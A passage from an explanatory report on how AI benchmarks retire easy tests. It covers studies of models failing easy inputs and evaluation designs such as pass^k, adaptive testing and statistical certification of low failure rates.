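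Two more revisions followed within the year. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced two sets of agent tasks with harder ones and removed IFBench, another instruction-following test, because it no longer separated the leading models well enough. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond because it was saturated. In 2024, Hugging Face had described GPQA as extremely hard, with most models scoring close to random. The September revision also doubled the weight of private test material to 40% to make it harder for laboratories to game the score.

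Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations. One uses only the 40 hardest of the 70 physics tasks in CritPt. Examination boards reuse some questions, called anchor items, from one year to the next so that scores stay comparable, but an index that keeps changing its tests loses this basis for comparison. Raschka, who publishes dated snapshots of the Index, warns that differences in scores between versions may come from changes in the tests as well as in the models.

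All of these changes introduced harder material, but excessive ease was only one of the stated reasons. Faulty answer keys and training on test questions are reasons to replace a test of any difficulty, and new questions as easy as the old ones could have fixed both problems. Hugging Face and Artificial Analysis chose harder questions because they also wanted their leaderboards to separate the leading models.

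### What a launch page reports

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the launch page for one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, has a results table covering 14 benchmarks, including long programming projects, protein design, robot control and freelance jobs. Apart from one Elo rating, calculated from head-to-head comparisons, the scores listed for the new model range from 41.3% to 89.6%. Three of them are from Mythos 5.2, a sibling model with restricted access.

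The previous generation scored between 17.9% and 83.5% on the same tests, so each left at least 16 points of room for improvement. None is a test that current models nearly always pass. Some of the tasks may still be easy for people, since one benchmark involves using ordinary computer programs and another reading charts. The table also omits how often a model succeeds on every one of several attempts.

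A table of hard tests is a reasonable match for the tasks Fable 5.2 is meant for, because Anthropic sells it for the hardest technical work. Anthropic recommends a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, for most everyday work, but the table reports that model's scores on the same hard tests. A customer choosing a model for routine tasks therefore learns little from the table about how often Opus 5.5 gets them wrong. Nearly all the scores also come from each model's highest available effort setting, which costs more and takes longer than many users would accept for a simple request.

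A launch page is advertising, and companies put other results in the longer documents released with a model. Independent testers, who have no model to sell, give similar prominence to hard tasks. Artificial Analysis runs five of the nine evaluations in its Index three or five times per task but averages the results, so the score doesn't show how consistent a model is. It does measure consistency, using pass^5, on a set of 80 data-analysis tasks, but that set doesn't count towards the Index.

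The Index does reward some kinds of care. AutomationBench has models carry out office workflows across several business programs, and a model scores zero on a task if it breaks a rule, however much of the work it completed. Another 5% of the Index depends on how rarely a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, which is closer than plain accuracy to what Kalai and colleagues proposed. These rules discourage certain errors on hard tasks, but a buyer can't use them to judge how a model does on easy ones.

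### The tests that companies keep to themselves

The best evidence against the worry about easy inputs comes from companies' advice to other developers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes *capability evals* from *regression evals*. A capability eval contains tasks that an agent usually fails, so that developers have something to improve. A regression eval contains tasks that the agent already handles. Its pass rate should be nearly 100%, so any drop is a warning that a change has broken something.

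Anthropic recommends that once an agent passes most of a capability eval, developers move the tasks into a regression suite that they run continuously. Public leaderboards do almost the reverse and stop showing a test once models pass it. Anthropic also recommends measuring pass^k for customer-facing agents.

The tasks in these suites often come from users. Anthropic advises developers to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, and to turn problems from bug reports and support requests into tests. In a training course, it also advises making every failure in live use a permanent regression test. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* says builders of coding agents need a set of behavioural tests more than a higher benchmark score.

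When Anthropic added web search to its Claude chatbot, the developers had to stop the model from searching unnecessarily. They tested it on questions that required a search, such as the weather, and on ones it could answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes. Anthropic concluded that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization", since a team that tested only whether the model searched when it should could end up with one that searched for almost everything. This is a small example of the response step, but here the developers noticed the problem and added the missing easy cases.

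The reassurance this offers depends on what the suites contain. A set of 50 tasks can reveal a serious breakdown but can easily miss rare failures. Anthropic says that small sets are enough early on, when changes have large effects, and that mature products may need larger sets. A graduated suite also covers only what developers once thought worth testing, so it will not include an elementary question that nobody expected a model to get wrong.

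Even a good regression suite is better at preventing decline than at producing improvement. If a model passes 97% of a suite both before and after a training run, the developers have evidence that the run did no great harm, and they can release the model. They can leave the remaining 3% unfixed unless someone insists on a higher pass rate. Regression suites are therefore better at guarding against the risk that work on hard problems will damage performance on easy ones than against the risk that developers will neglect the easy ones.

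Such tests are also hard to run well. *Building an internal agent*, a developer's account of setting up a test suite for a company's own workflows, reports that the results are very informative when every test passes or every test fails, but that most runs fall in between. The developer blames much of this on careless test prompts and simulated data. A team that keeps seeing mixed results may learn to ignore a few failures, including real ones.

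Customer complaints fill some of the gaps. Anthropic says it combines tests of its coding agent with live monitoring, user research and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a product. But it warns that user feedback is sparse and mostly concerns severe problems. A person who gets one wrong answer to a simple question may not report it or even notice it.

### Do public scores change training?

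The most direct sign of optimizing for benchmarks in this record is Hugging Face's finding that some fine-tuning datasets contained GSM8K and TruthfulQA. This doesn't prove an attempt to raise scores, because developers may have included the benchmarks as useful training data or copied a dataset without checking it. Hugging Face also found that several models at the top of its leaderboard were experiments produced by more than 20 rounds of fine-tuning and merging, and that many of the models it tested had few users. This looks like work aimed at the leaderboard, but much of it came from hobbyists and small groups.

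The evidence is less direct for the large companies. The exposure OpenAI found on SWE-bench Verified could have been unintentional, because the problems come from public code that many companies use for training. Artificial Analysis clearly believes that laboratories game its scores, or could, since it has moved weight to private tests, but its announcement gives no example. Anthropic writes that evals can supply "metrics researchers can optimize against", though it is describing tests that a company builds for its own products. None of these accounts documents a training run that a company continued or abandoned because of a public score.

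Companies also use benchmarks for purposes other than steering training. OpenAI says that tracking progress in software engineering is part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. This tracking requires hard tasks, because easy ones would not show when a model had acquired a dangerous new ability.

The public record supports the claim that leaderboards have replaced easier tests with harder ones, and that at least one leading company launches its models almost entirely on results that leave room for improvement. It does not show how much a company privately spends on reliability, since the published tables would look the same whether it spent heavily or almost nothing. Only internal records of staff time, computing budgets and the reasons for keeping one version of a model over another would show that.

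Artificial Analysis still tests new models on IFBench, with five attempts at each of its 294 questions, although the results stopped counting towards the Index in June 2026. These results would provide some outside evidence of how developers respond when a test is retired. If they respond as Chicago's schools did, errors on IFBench should fall more slowly after that date than before. The comparison would use the same questions before and after the incentive changed, but it would be imperfect because developers can still see the published scores and the remaining errors may be the hardest to fix.

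## Tests of released models: failures on easy inputs

Company documents contain little information about how much work goes into easy inputs, but anyone with access to a released model can test how well it handles them. These tests provide evidence about the outcome step of the claim.

### An early study with human ratings of difficulty

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models dating from 2020 to 2023. They came from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and BLOOM, a family built by an open scientific project. The questions covered addition, anagrams, the location and size of cities, science, and practical tasks such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. Each type of question had 15 wordings.

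To measure difficulty as people see it, the team looked for features that matched what people expected to find hard, such as the number of carried digits in a sum. It then converted these features to a scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail.

Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but it was rarely perfect even on easy questions. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on easy and medium questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level. Zhou and colleagues describe how this can confuse users. A model that can add numbers of 50 digits or more may fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed when the same sum is written with a plus sign.

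The early models often gave no usable answer. Later ones nearly always answered, but many of their answers were plausible but wrong. This is what one would expect from scoring that rewards guessing, although much of the early "avoidance" was irrelevant text rather than an admission of ignorance. Among LLaMA and BLOOM versions with the same pretraining, those further trained to follow instructions avoided fewer questions and made more errors.

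Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers wanted models "to excel in the benchmarks by getting more instances right", without necessarily getting all the easy ones right. They also suggest that larger training collections may contain more difficult examples, which could outweigh the simple ones. Both suggestions resemble the claim about benchmarks, but the study tested neither.

Some of the "easiest" questions were not easy for people either. The three example city questions all had expected failure rates above 90%. The study also left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, so it is better evidence about the models of its time than about current ones.

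### Old benchmarks without the faulty questions

Vendrow and colleagues made a more precise count by cleaning samples of fifteen older benchmarks. They gave every question to several models and inspected by hand any that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the benchmarks and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions, which left 3,000 questions. They call the results *platinum benchmarks*, meaning tests clean enough for a perfect score to be possible.

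This procedure keeps the questions that every model answers correctly, so it doesn't inflate the error rate as adversarial filtering does. The table gives the number of errors for six of the 24 models tested, all available by January 2025. The totals exclude the one benchmark that uses images.

| Model | School mathematics (274 questions) | Pronouns (195 questions) | All text questions (2,752) | Overall error rate |
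|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, high effort | 2 | 5 | 13 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 7 | 29 | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 3 | 3 | 39 | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o (November) | 7 | 12 | 66 | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 27 | 135 | 4.9% |
| Mistral Small | 19 | 39 | 275 | 10.0% |

In one of the pronoun questions, someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, said that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. Correcting faults in the pronoun test reduced the average number of errors per model only from 16.6 to 15.0. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, corrections reduced the average from 18.8 to 4.3, so most of the apparent failures there had been faults in the test.

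Some errors were rare across the benchmarks but very common on a particular kind of question. When asked which of two events in a passage had happened second, three of the models named the first event more than 85% of the time. An earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the answer to a division problem even when it was already a whole number, and did so on 20% of specially constructed problems whose answers were prime numbers. Such an error barely changes a benchmark average, but someone whose work involves many questions of that kind would see it often.

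These results support part of the argument that researchers lose interest in old benchmarks before models have mastered them. Some developers stopped reporting scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, while models were still making real mistakes on it. But more capable models generally made fewer errors, and o1 made none on ten of the fifteen benchmarks. Progress on easy questions therefore continued even though developers rarely used these tests any more. It might have been faster with more attention, but the error counts don't measure that.

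At high effort, o3-mini missed only one of the 274 school mathematics questions, but it missed 35 of the 164 questions in one reading test, more than any other model. Mistral Small, which had the worst overall score, missed 21 on that reading test. A single scale of ability would not predict this pattern, and person-fit statistics can detect such irregularities. Since this is one model on one test, the cause could be as simple as how o3-mini handled the instructions.

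The models in the table are several generations older than those on sale in late 2026, so current flagship models probably have lower error rates. The fall from 2.4% for GPT-4o to 0.5% for o1 shows how quickly such figures can go out of date.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

An agent that books travel or issues refunds needs to succeed repeatedly, so researchers have also measured how much agents' results vary. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant, and τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

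Each model attempted every task five times. If it succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its *outcome consistency* on that task is

(2*p* − 1)².

Five successes give a value of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The model's score is the average over all tasks. If a model had a 97% chance of success on every attempt, its expected score with five attempts per task would be about 0.91.

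Outcome consistency remained low across the models, including recent ones. The team also assessed overall reliability by combining outcome consistency with other measures, such as how well a model coped with rephrased instructions and how well its stated confidence matched its results. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, although accuracy rose substantially. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Models became noticeably better at judging how likely they were to be right, but not at producing the same result each time.

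The formula may explain part of this slow improvement. Five failures also give a value of 1, so a model that always fails a task counts as perfectly consistent. If its successor succeeds three times out of five, its outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.04 even though it is more useful. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Small models may also score well because they fail the same tasks every time. Pass^*k* avoids this problem because it counts only repeated success.

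The team turned the models' randomness setting down to zero where it could, but the results still varied. It also corrected an error in how an earlier version of the study calculated consistency, so older accounts may give different figures.

These results concern consistency more than easy inputs, because many of the tasks require several steps and tools. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of medical assessment, found a similar problem when it ran twelve models three times each. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed completely on at least one run, so a buyer who saw only a successful run would have ranked them among the best.

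### Pictures that people find easy

The widest gap between people and models in these studies is in vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a benchmark of 17 tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly. Examples include following a tangled rope to its other end, counting separate areas of grassland in an aerial photograph, and finding pieces of fabric that match a template. A program generates each puzzle and its answer, and an image generator turns the puzzle into a realistic picture. The test has five pictures for each task, or 85 in all.

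Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per picture. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and got every question wrong on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. With only five pictures per task, the results for individual tasks are uncertain, but the overall gap is too large to be due to chance.

The mistakes suggest that the models had trouble seeing the pictures rather than reasoning about them. Models undercounted objects, and by more as the pictures became more crowded. When listing the points along a path, they usually made a mistake within the first two steps. When comparing two panels, they tended to report no change. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the highest setting increased the cost per question nearly a hundredfold but raised accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%.

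Zhang and colleagues then let agents write and run their own image-analysis code. The agent based on Fable 5 scored 50.6%, the one based on GPT-5.5 scored 37.6%, and the one based on Claude Opus 4.8 scored 24.7%. The code worked well for comparing shapes but often failed on realistic textures. When it failed, the agents missed mistakes that a person could have seen at a glance, such as a traced line jumping from one strand of rope to another.

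The team sampled the pictures from its generators instead of choosing ones that models had failed. But it deliberately chose tasks that require repeatedly looking back at the picture, which current models do poorly. The 10.6% figure therefore does not apply to pictures in general. The much older GPT-4o made six errors on the 248 photographic questions in the platinum set (2.4%).

The worry about retired benchmarks also doesn't apply well to these failures. The questions are easy for people but very hard for models, so models have plenty of room to improve on a benchmark that contains them.

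### The car wash question

The question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash tests everyday reasoning rather than vision. Opper, a company that provides access to many AI models, asked 53 models the question once, and 11 correctly chose to drive. It then asked each model ten more times. Only five were right every time, 33 were never right, and the other 15 were right some of the time. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten.

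A correct choice didn't always come from correct reasoning. On its first attempt, Perplexity's Sonar correctly chose driving, but its reason was that producing the food that fuels a walk causes pollution. It gave the same argument in the later runs and concluded each time that the user should walk.

Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% correctly chose to drive. The rest made the same mistake as the models. Some of them may have clicked without thinking, but with this many errors the question does not quite count as easy for people.

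A model that answers a single question correctly may understand that the car has to be there, or it may have learned only that driving is the safer answer to questions of this type. To separate these possibilities, *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of questions that differ by a small edit. An unstated constraint rules out the convenient option in one version but not in the other. For example, a person needs a vehicle to move a couch but can carry a lamp.

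Their main test, CORE-100, has 100 such pairs. Human raters had to agree on the right answer to both versions, and the team fixed the questions before showing them to any model. If *p*_A is how often a model chooses the cautious option when the constraint applies, and *p*_R is how often it does so when the constraint is absent, then

selectivity = *p*_A − *p*_R.

A model that always chooses the cautious option gets every constrained question right but has a selectivity of zero.

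Human raters chose the cautious option 96% of the time when the constraint applied and 10% of the time when it didn't. DeepSeek V4 Pro came close, at 99% and 12%. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the five models with a perfect record in Opper's ten runs, scored 100% and 18%, while GPT-5.4 scored 92% and 31%. The human figures look somewhat better than they otherwise would because the team kept only the questions on which raters agreed.

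Most of these models therefore handled most hidden constraints well and often erred by being too cautious. They did much worse when an object had to be taken somewhere, as in the car wash question. The average model answered 73% of those questions correctly, compared with 92% or more for every other type of constraint. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires fitted to a car, the average model chose to drive only 46% of the time.

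Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models with downloadable weights. Six favoured walking at short distances and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need to bring the car shifted them toward driving at every distance, but at short distances the shift was too small to make them favour driving.

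The models in CORE-100 date from July 2026 or earlier. Testing newer models on the original question would reveal little, because the question and its answer are now widely known. In a later discussion that Opper published, one model's answer cited the earlier test and named models that had passed it.

### Changing the wording

Small changes to the instructions can greatly affect how often a model answers correctly. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose to drive in 20 attempts with the question alone. When told to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, it was right 85% of the time. The model already had the knowledge it needed but did not reliably use it.

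In a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the remedy often failed inside longer prompts. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same instructions produced 100 correct answers in 100 attempts when used alone. When they were placed inside two longer prompts of the kind that commercial products use, they produced no correct answers in 20 attempts with one prompt and 6 in 20 with the other. A developer who tested the instructions only on their own could therefore wrongly conclude that the product was safe from the error.

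Li and colleagues tried three general prompts with four models on the CORE-100 pairs. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for reaching the goal made it choose the cautious option more often when no constraint applied. A rewording that corrects a model's answer to one famous question may only bias the model toward that answer.

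### Does more reasoning solve the problem?

Models that reason at length before answering do better on some easy inputs. In the platinum set, o1 at high effort made one error on 268 high-school mathematics questions, while GPT-4o made 20. Extra reasoning helped very little with ActiveVision's pictures, and telling models to think step by step made almost no difference on CORE-100.

Some studies find failures in reasoning models by making simple tasks longer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used tasks that are easy but tedious for people, with settings that control their length or complexity. Leading models of the time could not solve any of the tasks once the settings were high enough. Accumulated errors partly explain this. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete ten steps without a mistake 99% of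 the time, but a thousand steps only 37% of the time. A model can therefore be nearly perfect on a short task and still fail a longer version, so the most useful result is the length at which it starts to fail.

Newer models can also succeed on tasks that earlier models failed. Earlier studies had concluded that language models could not reliably solve even simple planning tasks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested newer models on 360 new and fairly difficult planning tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them and the best specialized planning program solved 234, while the older GPT-3.5 had solved none.

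### Famous failures are not a random sample

People share the easy questions that a model answers absurdly, but not the thousands it answers correctly. A list of these failures alone doesn't show how often the model fails, because it doesn't record how many questions people tried. If a model fails one ordinary easy question in 1,000, and 1,000 users try 100 questions each, they will find about 100 failures, enough for a long list. They would find just as many if the model failed one question in 10,000 and ten times as many users tried it.

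Researchers who build benchmarks from such failures create the same problem deliberately. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests that cannot work as stated, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The requests include figures that invite a calculation. The researchers kept a request only if a strong reasoning model failed it, and rewrote those that the model handled too easily. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, handled 54.8% of the requests correctly, and eight models scored below 30%.

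Wu and colleagues state that SaliTrap does not estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use. Four of its models also took CORE-100, whose builders did not choose questions for making models fail:

| Model | SaliTrap | CORE-100, constraint applies | CORE-100, average of both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 100% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% | 92% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.8% | 96% | 92.1% |
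| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 99% | 93.8% |

SaliTrap and CORE-100 differ in how they rank the models as well as in the level of the scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro is last of the four on SaliTrap and first on the paired score for CORE-100. Question selection cannot account for the whole difference, because SaliTrap requires a model to point out the problem in its own words, while CORE-100 offers two options. The grammar test M-GATE allows a closer comparison because it uses the same task for selected and ordinary sentences. Models that scored near chance on the selected sentences did well on the ordinary ones.

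Faulty questions can also inflate the number of failures. Ansari and colleagues audited apparent failures on six physics benchmarks and traced 63% of them to errors in the benchmarks. Vendrow and colleagues' procedure avoided both problems, so their overall failure rates of 0.5% to 10% better indicate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions than the scores on SaliTrap or ActiveVision do, though only for models from early 2025.

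Selected failures still prove that a weakness exists, and people who regularly send that kind of input need to know about it. Developers can also use the questions to check whether a later model has the same weakness, as long as that model has not learned the answers from the published test.

### No comparison group

These studies show that released models fail some easy inputs, but not whether hard benchmarks are responsible, because none of the studies compares models whose developers used different mixes of benchmark questions.

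The perceptual errors on ActiveVision and the mistake on the car wash question could have arisen with any mix of benchmarks. The remaining errors on the platinum questions fit the claim best, because those questions come from tests that developers had largely abandoned. However, more capable models made fewer of these errors.

Tracking error rates across model generations would not fill this gap by itself. In Chicago, researchers could compare pupils before and after test results began to carry penalties. The leading AI companies, however, have all used much the same public benchmarks and moved to harder ones at about the same time. Their models also changed in size, data and training methods, so there is no group of otherwise similar models that shows how often current models would have failed if the easy tests had stayed in use.

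## Benchmark designs that keep easy items

Researchers can change how they build and score new benchmarks. Several existing designs give easy items more influence than a plain average does.

In the worked example from the theory section, only 20% of the benchmark's items were easy for models, compared with 90% of users' inputs. The developer could raise accuracy on easy items from 97% to 99.9% or on hard items from 30% to 40%. Which of these raises the score more depends on the scoring rule.

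| Scoring rule | Gain from the easy improvement | Gain from the hard improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.58 points | 6 points |
| Average reweighted to users' inputs | 2.6 points | 0.2 points |
| Separate score for easy items | 2.9 points | 0 |
| Pass^8 | 4.2 points | 0.04 points |

The last row assumes that attempts are independent and that all items in a group are equally likely to succeed.

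### Reweighting and separate scores

An evaluator who wants to reweight a benchmark to a target distribution first has to choose the target, and different users need different ones. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists several possible measures for a language-model service, including the chance of failure per task and the expected severity of a failure. Publishers could release results item by item so that each user can apply their own weights.

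Reweighting adds no information about easy inputs. With only 100 easy items, the reweighted score in the example has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so even a gain of 2.6 points could be luck.

Sun and colleagues match a target by removing items instead. Their program divides the target distribution into slices of equal probability and keeps the unused item closest to each slice's midpoint. They tested this with an even spread as the target, but it works with any other distribution. If the evaluator in the example pruned the benchmark to match users' inputs, only about 111 of the 500 items would remain, because the benchmark has too few easy ones.

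Reporting a separate score for each difficulty level avoids having to decide how much weight each level gets. *CORE-Bench* (2024), for example, has Easy, Medium and Hard levels. But people may look only at the hardest level. The survey of 25 benchmarks by Sun and colleagues included CORE-Bench's Hard level but not the other two.

### Filling gaps in difficulty

Where a benchmark has no items at some level of difficulty, someone has to write them. Sun and colleagues automated much of this work with a procedure called BenchFill:

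1. Find the widest gap between neighbouring items and take its midpoint as the target difficulty.
2. Take the four items closest to the target and have a language model rewrite each one into four new questions, using other nearby items as a guide.
3. Have another model check the answers and discard questions with wrong ones.
4. Run a panel of models on the remaining questions and estimate their difficulty on the benchmark's IRT scale.
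5. Add these questions to the pool and repeat, for up to eight rounds, until one falls within 0.01 of the target.

Human experts then check the chosen question. In one case, the original problem had a difficulty of 0.750 and asked for the expected number of regions when two diameters and 25 random line segments divide a disk. A version with one diameter and eight random chords had a difficulty of 0.674, and the target was 0.671.

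The team added three questions to each of eight benchmarks, which reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. The average reduction was 32.7%, close to the 35.1% expected from perfectly placed questions. Rewriting the same number of questions without the feedback loop gave a 17.5% reduction.

To test whether the new questions helped detect progress, the team lightly fine-tuned three models to improve each one at difficulties around a gap. The original 30-question benchmarks detected none of the three improvements, but they detected all three with one BenchFill question added. The reported averages imply that success on the added questions rose by about 72, 84 and 100 percentage points, so most of the measured improvement came from a single question each time. This confirms that a well-placed question can reveal a local improvement, although the team had chosen where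 the improvement would occur.

As tested, BenchFill only fills difficulty gaps between existing items, so it never adds a question easier than the benchmark's easiest. An evaluator could target a lower difficulty, but IRT cannot reliably estimate the difficulty of questions that every model on the panel answers correctly.

### Adaptive benchmarks

Adaptive testing can keep an old benchmark useful for longer. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted a two-parameter item response theory model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag. When testing a new model, the program each time picks the unused item that is most informative at the model's estimated ability. It stops after a fixed number of items or once the estimate is precise enough.

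The team tested this on checkpoints saved during the pretraining of six models. On MMLU, the adaptive method predicted models' ranks on a related benchmark better than a random selection with fifty times as many items, and its scores fluctuated less between checkpoints. The method helped most on short tests. Across the benchmarks, it reduced the average error in predicted rank from 20.0 to 10.1 places with 10 items, but only from 9.1 to 8.3 with 500.

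The method also delayed saturation, which removes one reason for retiring a benchmark. In the last 30% of one training run, accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items stayed roughly level while the adaptive ability estimate kept rising. But the program delayed saturation by choosing harder items as the model improved, so it would hardly ever give a strong model the easiest items. If that model's accuracy on them slipped from 99.9% to 97%, its estimated ability might not change.

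Item selection also favours questions with high discrimination. This cut the average number of mislabelled questions in a 100-item MMLU test from 0.75 to 0.01. But the program would also tend to skip a sound question that strong models miss as often as weak ones, because its discrimination is low. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same selection rule to safety tests, where a rare failure on a simple request may matter more than a model's rank.

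Adaptive designs therefore save money partly by leaving out easy items that would reveal inconsistent performance. Evaluators can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of easy items, as examination boards do for topics they consider essential. They could pay for the easy items with the savings from the rest of the test.

### Scoring repeated success

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for tasks such as customer service, where an agent has to succeed every time. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, they estimate pass^k as

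C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. With six successes in eight runs and *k* = 3, this is 20/56, or 36%. Cubing the 75% success rate would give 42%, which overestimates pass^3 on average.

On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have handled some tasks quite reliably.

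Pass^k gives much more weight than a plain average to items that a model nearly always gets right. When the success rate on an item is *p*, a small improvement raises pass^k by about *kp*^(*k*−1) times as much as it raises average accuracy. With *k* = 8, one extra point of accuracy on an item adds about 6.5 points to its pass^8 at a success rate of 97%, but only 0.06 at 50%. The extra weight applies only to inconsistent failures, because moving an item from always wrong to always right raises pass^8 and average accuracy by the same amount.

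Benchmark builders often treat pass^k as a secondary result. Yao and colleagues kept single-attempt success as τ-bench's main score. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, adopts pass^k because industry needs consistent behaviour, but reports single-attempt results by default. *IDA-Bench* (2025), a test of data analysis, reports pass^k for only two models because of the cost. One of them, DeepSeek-V3, scored 25% on a single attempt but 5% when it had to succeed on all three.

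*SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by single-attempt success to separate consistency from ability. By that measure, DeepSeek-V3 scores 0.2 on IDA-Bench with *k* = 3, and GPT-4o scores 0.4 on CORE-Bench Hard, where its success rate fell from 22.2% to 8.9%. A model that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and fails the rest would score 1, so the ratio is useful only alongside the success rate.

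### The cost of certifying a low failure rate

A user who relies on a model may want evidence that its failure rate is below some limit, such as 0.1%. A model that fails exactly 0.1% of the time passes *n* independent trials in a row with probability 0.999^*n*, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 2,995. An evaluator therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%.

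*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same calculation for harmful outputs and finds that 299 trials are enough for a limit of 1%. A common shortcut, which *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses, puts the upper limit at 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. Reducing the limit tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many trials.

Each failure increases the number of trials needed to certify that a model's failure rate is below a given limit. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that certifying a limit of 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. For a limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence, one failure raises the requirement from about 3,000 trials to about 4,700. Evaluators have to choose the number of trials and permitted failures in advance, because adding trials until a model passes gives a bad model extra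 chances.

A test that permits no failures also rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. Running 10,000 trials and allowing four failures would raise that chance to 44%, and a model at the limit would still pass less than 5% of the time.

Faulty items have to be much rarer than the failures the test is meant to measure. If 0.1% of 3,000 items had wrong official answers, a perfect model would appear to fail about three times. Vendrow and colleagues discarded 26 of the 300 GSM8K questions they checked while building their platinum benchmarks, a fault rate of nearly 9%. Graders can also mark correct answers wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The model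 scored 95% after Anthropic fixed such faults and gave it a less restrictive setup.

Measuring rare failures can take less computation when a program can generate the questions. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned GSM8K questions into templates with names and numbers that can be changed, so that each template has about 100,000 versions. Failures clustered on a few values. In one template about coloured balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, came from versions that included the fraction 2/7.

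The team's program starts with random versions, records which values cause failures, and then samples those values more often. It divides each failure's weight by how much more often it sampled that version than random sampling would, so the estimate still describes the full set. In the best case, this matched the precision of random sampling with 156 times fewer runs. On one template, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, a difference an ordinary benchmark would probably miss.

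Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when a majority vote over several attempts gave the wrong answer. Because this filters out most random slips, a user who asks a question once may see more errors than the reported failure rates suggest.

### Repeated runs and different items

An evaluator can run 3,000 trials by testing 3,000 different items once each or 100 items 30 times each. If a model fails every item 0.1% of the time at random, both tests are equally likely to catch a failure. But if it always fails one item in 1,000 and never fails the rest, the test with 100 items has a 90% chance of missing the problem, however many times the evaluator repeats it, while the test with 3,000 items has only a 5% chance.

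A certificate for a broad range of requests therefore needs many different items. Repeating some of them shows whether failures are random or systematic, which helps developers decide how to fix them. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency over repeated runs separately from robustness to rewording. Versions of one template fall between repeats of a single item and entirely different items, since 3,000 versions of a question about fish can support a claim about that template but not about arithmetic in general.

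### A benchmark in two parts

No single set of items is good both for ranking strong models and for certifying that they rarely fail on easy inputs. A benchmark could instead have two parts, with a blueprint like this:

| | Hard part | Easy part |
|---|---|---|
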